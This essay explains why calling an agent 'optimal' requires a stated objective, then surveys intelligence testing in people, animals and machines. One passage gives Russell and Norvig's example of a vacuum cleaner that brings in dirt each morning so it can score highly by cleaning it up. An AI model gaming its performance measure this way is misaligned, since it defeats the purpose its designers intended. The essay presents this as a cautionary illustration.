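# Optimal agents, objectives and the definition of intelligence

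## What makes an agent optimal, and why the word needs an objective

In artificial intelligence, economics and control engineering, an optimal agent is one that does at least as well as any other agent could, by some stated standard of success. Much of the theory of machine intelligence grew out of this idea. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defines intelligence as the ability to act successfully, which means choosing actions that are likely to achieve one's objectives. He points out that economists already called this rationality, and control theorists called it optimal control.

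All of these fields start from an objective that somebody has supplied. An engineer who wants the optimal temperature schedule for a chemical vat has already decided that yield matters and roughly how much fuel it is worth. "The optimal policy" means the policy that maximises some objective, so the phrase doesn't identify any policy until the objective is specified. Discussions of intelligence often leave the objective out and speak of an optimal agent, or a perfectly intelligent one, as though the description were complete.

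### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, apply this deliberately broad definition to people, robots, software and even a clock, which they treat as a degenerate agent that observes nothing and moves its hands.

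A policy is the complete rule by which an agent picks an action after any history of observations. One can think of it as a table that lists an action for every possible history. For real problems the table would be far too long to store (Russell and Norvig put the one for chess at about 35<sup>100</sup> entries), so a practical agent runs a compact program that produces each action when it is needed. A policy is deterministic if the same history always leads to the same action. Otherwise the agent chooses partly at random.

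Judging whether the agent's actions are good requires an objective as well as the table or program. An objective is anything that ranks outcomes as better or worse, and one that gives each outcome a number is a utility function. Russell and Norvig want an outside observer to set the standard, because an agent that graded itself could succeed by deluding itself. They note that people are notorious for deciding they never really wanted what they failed to get. The agent doesn't need to contain a statement of the standard. For example, a calculator's square-root routine can perform very well with no explicit record of how anyone will score it.

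Often the utility is the sum of the rewards, which are numbers the agent receives at each step. In a later edition of the same chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares earns one point per clean square per step for 1,000 steps. Its policy is to suck up dirt if there is any on its square and otherwise move to the other square. Under the chapter's assumptions, no policy has a higher expected score. But if a point is deducted for every movement, the same policy does badly, because the vacuum cleaner keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean.

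Outcomes are usually uncertain, so an optimal agent maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Hay's lecture slides *Optimal Agents* (2005) illustrate this with a robot that looks for a pet. A turtle is worth 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider −10. One plan finds the turtle with probability 0.6 and the spider with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 6 − 4 = 2. Another finds the cat with probability 0.8, nothing with 0.15 and the spider with 0.05, so its expected utility is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The cat plan is better, even though a turtle is worth more than a cat. If the spider were worth 0 instead, the turtle plan would be better, with an expected utility of 6 against 4. When utility is a total of rewards, the expected total that a policy earns in an environment is called its value, written V.

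### Three steps that show the gap

Hay defines an optimal agent as one with maximal expected utility, so the term depends on a utility function. Without one, "optimal" is incomplete, like "the nearest station" without a location to measure from.

A short proof shows that a policy that is good for one objective need not be even roughly good for most others, so the details of the objective matter. Suppose an agent acts for a fixed number of steps, T, in an environment whose current state it can see.

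1. Under a constant reward, every policy is optimal. If each step pays c whatever the agent does, every policy collects cT, and so all of them share the maximum.
2. For any deterministic policy, some reward makes that policy uniquely optimal. Pay 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do in the current state, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy collects T, the most that anyone can collect, and an agent that departs from it collects less.
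3. Negating a reward turns its best policy into its worst. A change of sign in every reward changes the sign of every policy's value, so the whole ranking turns upside down.

Any fixed way of behaving, including driving in circles or standing still, is therefore the optimal policy for some reward and the worst policy for the negative of that reward, so calling a policy optimal without specifying the reward doesn't rule out any behavior.

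The same ideas cause problems in research on inferring a goal from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that all policies are equally good when the reward is always zero. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a reward of 1 for following a given policy, and the negative of that reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that several distinct rewards can share one optimal policy.

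The proof depends on three conditions. First, the part that uses a constant reward requires a fixed number of time steps. If the agent instead receives −1 at every step until it leaves a maze, the reward is constant but favours quick exits. Second, the policy is uniquely optimal only among policies that differ in a state the agent might reach. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state example in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can separate them. Third, the policy must be deterministic. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward, meaning one that ignores everything before the current state, makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the unique best policy, because if the mixture earns the maximum, each move must also earn it alone.

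A looser task than "follow this policy" may have no such reward. Abel and colleagues consider a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable. Any Markov reward that makes all four optimal also makes zigzags optimal, because where left and up are both best moves, the robot can switch between them without losing any reward. Abel and colleagues also sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward that fitted. A reward that depends on the past avoids the robot's problem, since it can favor repeating the previous move, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a way of reconstructing the state that resolves a similar counterexample. A task can therefore have a clear objective that no Markov reward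 expresses.

Ruling out a reward that gives 1 for following a particular policy requires a criterion for choosing objectives, and the definition of "optimal" doesn't include one. It is fair to object that this reward copies the policy into the objective, and that nobody would call an agent clever for maximising it. We could require objectives to be useful to people, for example, or simple to state, but we would have to justify either requirement separately.

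### A robot with two routes

The effect also appears without artificial rewards. Suppose a delivery robot can use a fast route, which takes 10 minutes and leaves 95% of parcels intact, or a slow route, which takes 20 minutes and leaves 99% intact. Its score is the percentage of parcels left intact minus w percentage points for each minute.

| Price of a minute, w | Fast route | Slow route | Optimal choice |
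|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 99 | slow |
| 0.3 | 92 | 93 | slow |
| 0.4 | 91 | 91 | either |
| 1 | 85 | 79 | fast |

The slow route saves four more parcels in every hundred but takes ten minutes longer, a gain of 0.4 points per extra minute. The slow route is better if a minute is worth less than that, and the fast route is better if it is worth more. The robot's map, breakage estimates and planning are the same in every row of the table. Two managers who see it take the fast route may agree on every fact about the robot and the roads, yet disagree about whether it chose well, only because they value a minute differently.

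Some routes can be ranked without a value for w. A third route that took 25 minutes and left 90% of parcels intact would lose to both of the others at any w of zero or more. A partly specified objective can therefore rule out bad policies, which is very useful in practice. But the ranking still depends on an objective, because it assumes that intact parcels are good and lost minutes are bad. A packaging researcher who wanted as many breakages as possible to study would choose the third route.

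### Beliefs, patience and computing power

A value for w does not finish the job. "Optimal" also needs a prior, meaning the weights given to possible environments before the agent observes anything. In their 1995 work Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define the value of an agent f over a set of environments as

V(f, **E**) = Σ p(E) V(f, E),

that is, its value in each environment E, weighted by the probability p(E) of that environment. The robot's 95% could be such an average. Say the fast route leaves 97% of parcels intact on a dry day and 87% on a flooded one, and the robot gives floods a probability of 0.2. At w = 0.5 the fast route then leads by 90 to 89. Raise the probability of a flood to 0.4 and the average falls to 93%, the score falls to 88, and the slow route is optimal. Neither the roads nor the objective changed.

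What counts as optimal also depends on time preference, which is commonly expressed as a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 at the next step, an agent with γ = 0.9 should wait, because waiting is worth 1.8, and an agent with γ = 0.3 should not, because waiting is worth only 0.6. The period over which performance is measured matters too. Russell and Norvig warn that measuring a vacuum cleaner's first hour favours machines that start fast, even if they do little afterwards. Over a longer period, a steady but mediocre cleaner and an energetic one that takes long breaks can have the same average, and the *Intelligent Agents* chapter in the later edition raises the question of which is better.

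Hay gives a fuller list of what a designer must specify before his definition picks out an agent: the possible inputs, outputs and effects, the utility function, and probabilities for how the environment will respond and for what a complete history implies about the effect that matters. One set of these choices gives AIXI, the theoretical "perfect agent" of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

Hay's inventory omits a limit on computation. His optimal agent in effect plans its entire life before its first action. It lays out every possible sequence of actions and observations as a tree and works back from the ends, taking the best branch wherever it has a choice and the probability-weighted average wherever the environment responds. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, the tree has 4<sup>20</sup> endings after twenty steps, more than a trillion.

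A limit can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When players with unlimited reasoning powers meet for a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

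### Rationality and perfection

The textbooks distinguish two standards that people often conflate when they talk about "the best choice". A rational agent achieves the best expected performance given its observations and prior knowledge. A perfect agent would achieve the best actual performance, but no designer can build one without a way to foresee the future. Russell and Norvig imagine someone who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, finds no traffic nearby and starts to cross, when a cargo door falls off an airliner overhead and kills him. Crossing was rational because it nearly always works and he could not have foreseen the door. A pedestrian with a radar for falling doors would have been more successful but, on their account, no more rational.

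Similarly, the fast route is the rational choice for the delivery robot at w = 1, even if a pothole then breaks half the load.

Wilful ignorance is still irrational under this definition. An agent that crosses a busy road without looking has no evidence of the lorry coming towards it, but Russell and Norvig give two reasons why a rational agent would look first. Crossing without looking has a poor expected result, and looking would improve that result.

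They conclude that what is rational at a given moment depends on the performance measure, the agent's knowledge of the environment, its observations so far and the actions open to it. An omniscient agent could do without the knowledge and the observations, since it would already know how each action turns out. Even if it knew exactly how long each delivery route would take and which parcels would crack, it would still need the performance measure to weigh the time against the damage.

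### Russell's four definitions

Rationality in this sense still ignores the time an agent spends thinking. In the 1990s Russell came to see this as a basic fault in the theory of AI, and Russell and Subramanian compare four candidates for what the field should aim for.

The classical notion of an optimal agent is perfect rationality, which means maximising expected utility at every instant and is not what the textbook calls perfection. Russell and Subramanian trace it back to Aristotle's ethics, through early work on choice under uncertainty and John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism. Frank Ramsey in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947, formalised it in decision theory. Economists have used it as an abstract model of the people and firms in an economy. Their "economic man", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him, has complete information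 about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem. Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. He studied agents that stop at the first option to meet a preset level of aspiration. Russell and Subramanian grant that his work describes real decision-makers well, but they don't think it provides a general method for designing one. They object to perfect rationality because choosing takes computation and computation takes time, so no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments. Russell later wrote that nobody can maximise utility even in chess.

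Calculative rationality is a weaker standard. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game qualifies, even though it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on time before it chooses a move.

An agent with metalevel rationality chooses what to compute as well as what to do, and it picks the best combination for each decision, taking into account the time deliberation takes. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of this in 1971, using the example of a chess player who uses the time allowed for a move in whatever way leads to the best move. But choosing the best computations is also a computation, often a harder one than the original problem. Rough approximations do work, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead.

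Bounded optimality, the definition that Russell and Subramanian favour, gives up on optimal actions and looks for an optimal program. Fix a machine M, with its speed and memory, and a set of environments **E**. The bounded-optimal program is

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over every program l that M can run.

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of 2<sup>26</sup> different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of them must have the best expected performance in tournament chess. The standard of being the best program the machine can hold is therefore always attainable, which is its great advantage over perfect rationality.

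An attainable optimum can still be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian decline to name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, and prove their results for much simpler machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail sorter. The sorter must send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. It has several decision procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, which is the expected reward from acting on its answer. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

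If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure. If it always arrives after 8, the best program runs the 7-second one. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and scores an average of 0.21, while the 5-second procedure averages 0.25. If there is no deadline but every second lowers the score by c, then by their theorem the best program runs the procedure with the largest q − ct. This score has the same form as the delivery robot's, with quality in place of intact parcels and c in place of w. At c = 0.05, the slowest procedure scores highest.

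The machine and its procedures are the same in each case. The best program changes only because time enters the utility function differently. Bounded optimality accounts for the computing limit that perfect rationality ignores, but like perfect rationality, it takes the utility function and the probabilities as inputs.

A program can therefore be bounded-optimal for a badly chosen measure. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up. A clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score highly. In 2017 Russell recalled a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960, after seeing a program that had learned to play checkers better than its author. Wiener said that anyone who puts a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

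## Measuring intelligence in people, other animals and machines, from 1905 onward

Whenever psychologists test a mind, they face the problem Wiener warned about in machines. A test score measures success at a goal the tester chose, so it reflects ability only if the subject knows the goal and tries to achieve it. A schoolchild who has heard the instructions and wants to do well usually meets both conditions. A tester can't explain the goal to a fish, and a fish that scores badly may be pursuing a different one.

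### People and their ranks

The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905. Francis Galton had earlier measured reaction times, hearing and physical coordination, but Binet thought that fairly complex mental tasks would reveal more. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes his test as 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. Binet compared each child with others of the same age. He designed the test for children with learning problems, and its results turned out to predict how well children did at school.

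William Stern introduced the intelligence quotient, or IQ, in 1912. He divided a child's mental age, the age at which a typical child gets the same test score, by the child's real age. Multiplied by 100, this gives a ten-year-old who performs like a twelve-year-old an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age, which never made sense for adults. A modern IQ shows where a person ranks within a population. Testers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation at 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of the comparison group, but the score doesn't show how many problems that person solved or how hard they were.

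Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, summarises this pattern as a single general factor, g. It typically explains around 40% of the variation in test performance, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), and it predicts school achievement and job performance better than any specific ability does. It is less clear what produces g. Burkart and colleagues mention a model in which separate skills help one another develop during childhood, so that the scores become correlated even though no single ability underlies them.

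In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point for research, and for people it works better than it sounds, because the standard tests all measure roughly the same thing. But the definition gives no reason to include one task and leave out another, which matters a great deal for machines. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else, so its measured intelligence depends almost entirely on how much arithmetic the tester includes.

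A rank within a population doesn't carry over to machines either. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that new technology keeps changing the spread of performance. Suppose a program solves 60 problems out of 100, and the programs of its day average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Its IQ is 115. A year later the average is 80, with the same standard deviation, and the unchanged program's IQ is 70. Adding a million copies of a worse program to the comparison group would raise its IQ again. The general factor, g, has a similar limitation. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* notes that g describes the sample of people tested and does not measure how general any one of them is.

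### What an animal's failure can mean

Testers usually show an animal what they want by rewarding some of its actions with food. Legg and Hutter also chose reward to convey a goal in their own measure, because a machine may not understand language either. The drawback they describe is that an animal has to find out what the task is before it can solve it, so its score reflects both abilities.

An animal may fail a test because it can't solve the problem, because it hasn't worked out what earns the food, or because it doesn't want the food enough. Its senses and body also affect the result. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, and a human tester who relies on sight may never discover this.

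Animal intelligence tests are also hard to check against an independent measure. Children's IQ tests are somewhat credible because they predict school marks. The closest equivalent for animals might be survival and number of offspring, but Legg and Hutter remark that by that standard bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Because of these difficulties, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued in 1985 that researchers had no good evidence of any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, whether of kind or of degree. Two species differ in kind if one has a mental mechanism that the other lacks, and in degree if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, so that it learns faster or ends up with a better score. Macphail excluded humans because he believed that only they have a device for acquiring language. He called his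 claim of no difference a null hypothesis, meaning the assumption to keep until the evidence rules it out.

He attributed the apparent differences to what M. E. Bitterman had called contextual variables in 1965: the demands a test makes on the senses and limbs, how hungry the animal is, and how much it likes the reward. Most of the published replies were hostile, and one pair of commentators called the hypothesis an epitaph for the whole field.

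Matching tasks can test whether an animal grasps the idea of "same". The animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose between a circle and a vertical line. Because it could succeed by memorising which side to choose for each arrangement on the screen, researchers switch to new stimuli, such as red and green, and see whether it still chooses correctly. In one study, infant chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct and stayed at that level through the first 24 trials with new stimuli. Early pigeon studies found little convincing evidence of such transfer.

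Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe experiments in which pigeons transferred the rule if they had to peck the sample 10 or 20 times before the choices appeared. Pigeons that had to peck it once or not at all failed, apparently because they treated the whole display as one picture. In a later study, pigeons had to peck 20 times and still failed. They had been trained with two stimuli, which can form only four arrangements. Three stimuli can form twelve, which is a lot to memorise, and pigeons trained with three transferred the rule as well as monkeys had.

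Colombo and Scarf conclude that vertebrate species do not differ in kind, and that they differ in degree mainly in how much a tester has to adjust the conditions. But one could describe the same result as a difference in ability. The monkeys needed one response and two stimuli to learn the rule, while the pigeons needed twenty pecks and three stimuli. Learning a rule from less training is a large part of what people usually mean by intelligence.

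Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reject the hypothesis on other grounds. They argue that if contextual variables explained the differences between species, results should diverge more between distant relatives, whose senses and habits have less in common. In several tasks the opposite happens. Apes, parrots and crows can all follow a hidden reward as its container moves behind a series of screens and infer where it ended up. Four species of lemur cannot, although lemurs are much more closely related to apes than birds are.

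The lemurs do succeed when they can see the reward move, which shows that they want the food and understand that they should search for it. But this baseline rules out only the contextual variables that the two versions share. Hiding the reward might still add a demand, such as on attention, that has little to do with reasoning. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross et al., 2020) cites another difference that is hard to explain away. Primates learn to sort pictures into categories faster when a single visual feature is enough to do it, but pigeons do not.

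Macphail saw that nobody could list every contextual variable, let alone exclude them all. Zentall (2021) therefore doubts, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, that anyone could prove the hypothesis false. A hypothesis that no result could count against is a poor description of animals, but it is still reasonable to ask experimenters to try to rule out contextual variables. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) reviewed a collection of papers on the question in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. Nearly all the contributors agreed with Macphail that there are no differences of kind, but most thought he was wrong about differences of degree.

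### A fish that beat the apes

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, their "clients". Some clients live nearby and have to wait their turn. Others are visiting, and swim to another cleaner if they aren't served promptly. A cleaner that serves the visitor first can therefore feed from both.

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, recreated this choice with two plates of identical food. One plate stayed until the animal had eaten from it, but the experimenter removed the other at once if the animal did not choose it first. The animal got two portions if it ate from the temporary plate first, and otherwise only one. This is hard to learn because the first bite is the same either way, and the difference only appears afterwards.

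Each animal had 100 trials, in sessions of ten. Those that learned the rule then had up to 100 more with the plates' roles swapped. Primates that failed the first stage received extra training under easier conditions. All the capuchins and three of the orang-utans learned the rule that way and went on to the swap.

| Animals | Learned the rule in 100 trials | Relearned it after the swap |
|---|---|---|
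| Adult cleaner wrasse | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile cleaner wrasse | 1 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Orang-utans | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

The median adult fish needed 45 trials. Most of the primates that failed ended up always choosing the same side, which yields an average of one and a half portions per trial, three-quarters of the maximum. They may have had little incentive to learn to get the other half-portion of dried apple or breakfast cereal, since they were given fruit and treats several times a day anyway.

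When the researchers tried a five-minute wait between trials, as they had with the capuchins, the apes left and would not come back. Even with a 90-second wait, they later hit or grabbed the trays and often refused to take part. Salwiczek and colleagues blame this frustration for the apes' poor results after the swap, since apes are usually good at such reversals and better at them than capuchins.

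For the fish, they favour an explanation based on ecology and experience. Adult cleaners in the wild choose between a visiting client and a resident one more than twice an hour. Juveniles, which see far fewer visitors, nearly all failed the task. The adults may also have taken the disappearing plate for a departing client, because when it came back they stroked it, as they do to persuade real clients to stay. If so, a wrong choice carried a penalty for them that it did not carry for a chimpanzee. Two fish of a related species that roams the reef and follows its clients did worse than the adult cleaners. One never learned the rule, and the other could not learn its reversal.

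The samples were small and the procedures differed. The fish swam to the food while the primates reached for it, and the limit of 100 trials was the number within which all the adult fish had succeeded. Even so, the juveniles' results make it unlikely that the adults did better because fish are generally superior to apes. The adults were also not just following an inborn routine, because they coped with the swap even though a visiting client never becomes a resident in nature. The capuchins coped with the swap equally fast once they had learned the original rule, so their first 100 trials were a poor guide to their ability.

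### Self-control in 36 species

Salwiczek and colleagues based their task on how one species lives. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues instead gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food out of an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one. The animal passes if it goes round to an opening and fails if it bumps into the wall trying to reach the food directly. In the other task, A-not-B, the animal repeatedly finds food under one cup and then watches the experimenter move it to a different cup. Searching the old cup counts as an error.

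Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, much better than brain volume adjusted for body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better, but social group size made little difference. The study thus appeared to show a difference between species on a common scale, which Macphail had said was missing, and to offer an explanation for it.

However, only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to the crow genus, *Corvus*. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. Their results appear here beside some of MacLean and colleagues' scores.

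| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, yet neither species made a mistake. Larger brains went with higher scores among birds, but this relationship did not hold between birds and mammals. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that the great tit, whose brain is about 3% of the size of a raven's, scored 80%, the same as the rhesus macaque.

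The cylinder may also measure whether an animal knows about transparent surfaces. Kabadayi and colleagues obtained MacLean and colleagues' trial-by-trial records for the seven bird species and found that four of them improved over the ten trials, as they would if they were learning about clear plastic. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had all met transparent objects before. They made few errors, and some of these were not failures of restraint, since the birds nudged the tube as if to examine it. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats matched the apes, and that the size of the apparatus affects the result. Parrots do poorly on the cylinder task but are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether the task is a bad measure of motor self-regulation.

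The A-not-B task had bigger problems. Each animal had only one trial. A third cup, in the middle, never held food, and an animal that searched there apparently failed for lack of self-control, although it had formed no habit of looking there. The task also requires animals to follow a human hand. Bastos and Taylor report that New Caledonian crows did badly until researchers trained them to track hand movements, and then did about as well as great apes, so a low score may reflect poor hand tracking rather than poor self-control. This casts doubt on a more recent reading of the data. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) finds that only monkeys and apes scored above chance on the task, and concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to them.

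Even a perfect version of either task would measure something narrower than self-control in the ordinary sense. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, objects to the study's broad conclusion. Like Kabadayi and colleagues, he argues that the animals only had to suppress an unhelpful movement and never had to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. The two abilities may not go together, and in studies of dogs, scores on different tests of inhibition don't correlate. As an exception to the link with diet, *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) mentions pheasants that did poorly on the cylinder and similar tasks but ate a wider range of foods.

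### The elephant and the cube

Early in the twentieth century, Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees that used sticks and boxes to get bananas hung out of reach, and that seemed to find the solution suddenly. Elephants have large brains and use tools, but they had done badly in tests of this kind. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, tried again with three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington: two females, aged 61 and 33, and a seven-year-old male named Kandula.

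The researchers first put fruit beyond the bars of the enclosure and left bamboo sticks within reach. None of the elephants used a stick to get the fruit. They did pick up the sticks to scratch themselves, hit the walls and pry at the doors, so they could handle them well.

The researchers then hung a branch with fruit on it from a cable over the yard. They again provided sticks, and also gave the females a tub and Kandula a large plastic cube to stand on. In 28 sessions the females reached for the food but never moved the tub. Kandula did no better for six sessions. In the seventh he rolled the cube under the branch, put his front feet on it and took the food. The next day he used the cube nine times, including once to reach blossom on a tree at the edge of the yard. He later fetched it from a passageway, where he could not see it from the entrance. When the researchers took the cube away,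 he used a tractor tyre or a large ball instead.

Foerder and colleagues think the sticks were the problem in earlier tests. The testers had treated the trunk as a hand, but an elephant also uses the tip to smell and feel for food. To hold a stick, it has to curl the tip back, which shuts off both senses while it is reaching for food. Standing on a cube brings the tip closer to the fruit.

This is the clearest case here of a test that measured how well the task suited the animal's body. Kandula's ability and his liking for fruit were presumably much the same in the sixth session as in the seventh, and a tester who had offered only sticks would have recorded another failure for elephants. The result is weaker evidence about elephants in general, because two of the three never solved the problem. Those two wanted the food, judging by how they reached for it, but the idea may have been beyond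 them or may just never have occurred to them. Kandula's mother had moved objects and stood on them to reach things when she was young.

Whether Kandula had an insight is a separate dispute. He had already played with the cube and had learned to stand on a tub for medical checks. Nobody had taught him to combine the two, and he showed no trial and error with the cube before he succeeded, but he could have been trying out possibilities in his head.

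### A general factor in animals

Species are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. Some researchers instead test individuals of one species on several tasks and check whether the same ones do well throughout, as Spearman had done with people. Burkart and colleagues reviewed this work in 2017 and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They distinguished this from g, which is only a statistical result. For g to count as general intelligence, they required it to reflect reasoning and flexible behaviour. They thought that rodent studies were increasingly passing checks for this, but that researchers had hardly begun to apply them to primates and birds.

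The evidence from mice is the most developed. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) summarises experiments on mice in which one factor explained 38% to 43% of the variation in performance on five learning tasks. Scores on these tasks also correlated with working memory, as they do in people. Results have been similar for most bird species tested so far, though two factors were needed to explain the performance of song sparrows.

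The resemblance to the human figure of 40% is less impressive than it looks. Principal component analysis, a common way to extract such a factor, always finds a first component. If five tasks all correlate with each other at the same level r, that component explains a share of

(1 + 4r) / 5

of the variation. When the tasks are completely unrelated, r is 0 and the share is still 20%. A share of 40% requires an r of only 0.25. With few animals, chance alone can push the share above the floor.

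Many animal studies are in this range. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviews three earlier searches for a general factor, each with 15 correlations between tasks. The number of correlations below 0.25 was 12 in one search, 8 in another and 6 in the third. Such studies typically have fewer than 20 animals. In a much larger one, which Bastos and Taylor describe, 200 pheasant chicks attempted three foraging tasks and no chick was consistently better than the rest. The researchers suspected that motivation mattered more than ability. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that these statistical methods can mislead when researchers misapply them, and recommend models that analyse the tasks without first reducing them to a factor.

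Motivation could also produce a real general factor. If every task is rewarded with food, the hungriest mouse may do well at all of them, and so may the boldest, because it explores a new apparatus while others hang back. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) found a common factor in dogs and treats it as purely statistical until further checks support it, including whether it correlates with curiosity and a taste for novelty. Such a correlation is hard to interpret, since curious dogs may learn more over their lives or may just try harder during the test.

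Shuker, Barrett and colleagues make a more basic objection in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017). They regard g as a statistical abstraction rather than a trait that an animal has, so they don't think it can reveal how minds work or how they evolved. That seems right as a warning about what correlations alone can establish, and it is why Burkart and colleagues asked for independent checks. The evidence for a general factor is fairly good in mice and tentative in most other species. This evidence doesn't show whether a mouse is more intelligent than a pigeon, because each factor compares an animal only with others of its species.

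### From the imitation game to animal tests for machines

The best-known test of machine intelligence is a conversation. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

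The usual complaint about Turing's imitation game is that it measures how human a machine seems. In Turing's own example, a machine asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. A correct, instant answer would have given it away. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French compared the game to a test of flight invented by islanders who had only ever seen seagulls fly. They required any flying machine to be indistinguishable from a seagull on radar, so an aeroplane would fail. Turing had anticipated the objection. He accepted that a machine might think quite unlike a person and so lose the game, but replied that this needn't trouble anyone if a machine could be built that won it.

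In a Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, interrogators held five-minute conversations and then judged which participant was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a humanlike character, but only 36% of the time when they didn't. The instructions changed the model's objective but not its ability.

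The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even perfect conversation would not prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. After each line the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the one so far and prints the next line. It would talk as well as the people who compiled the list, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

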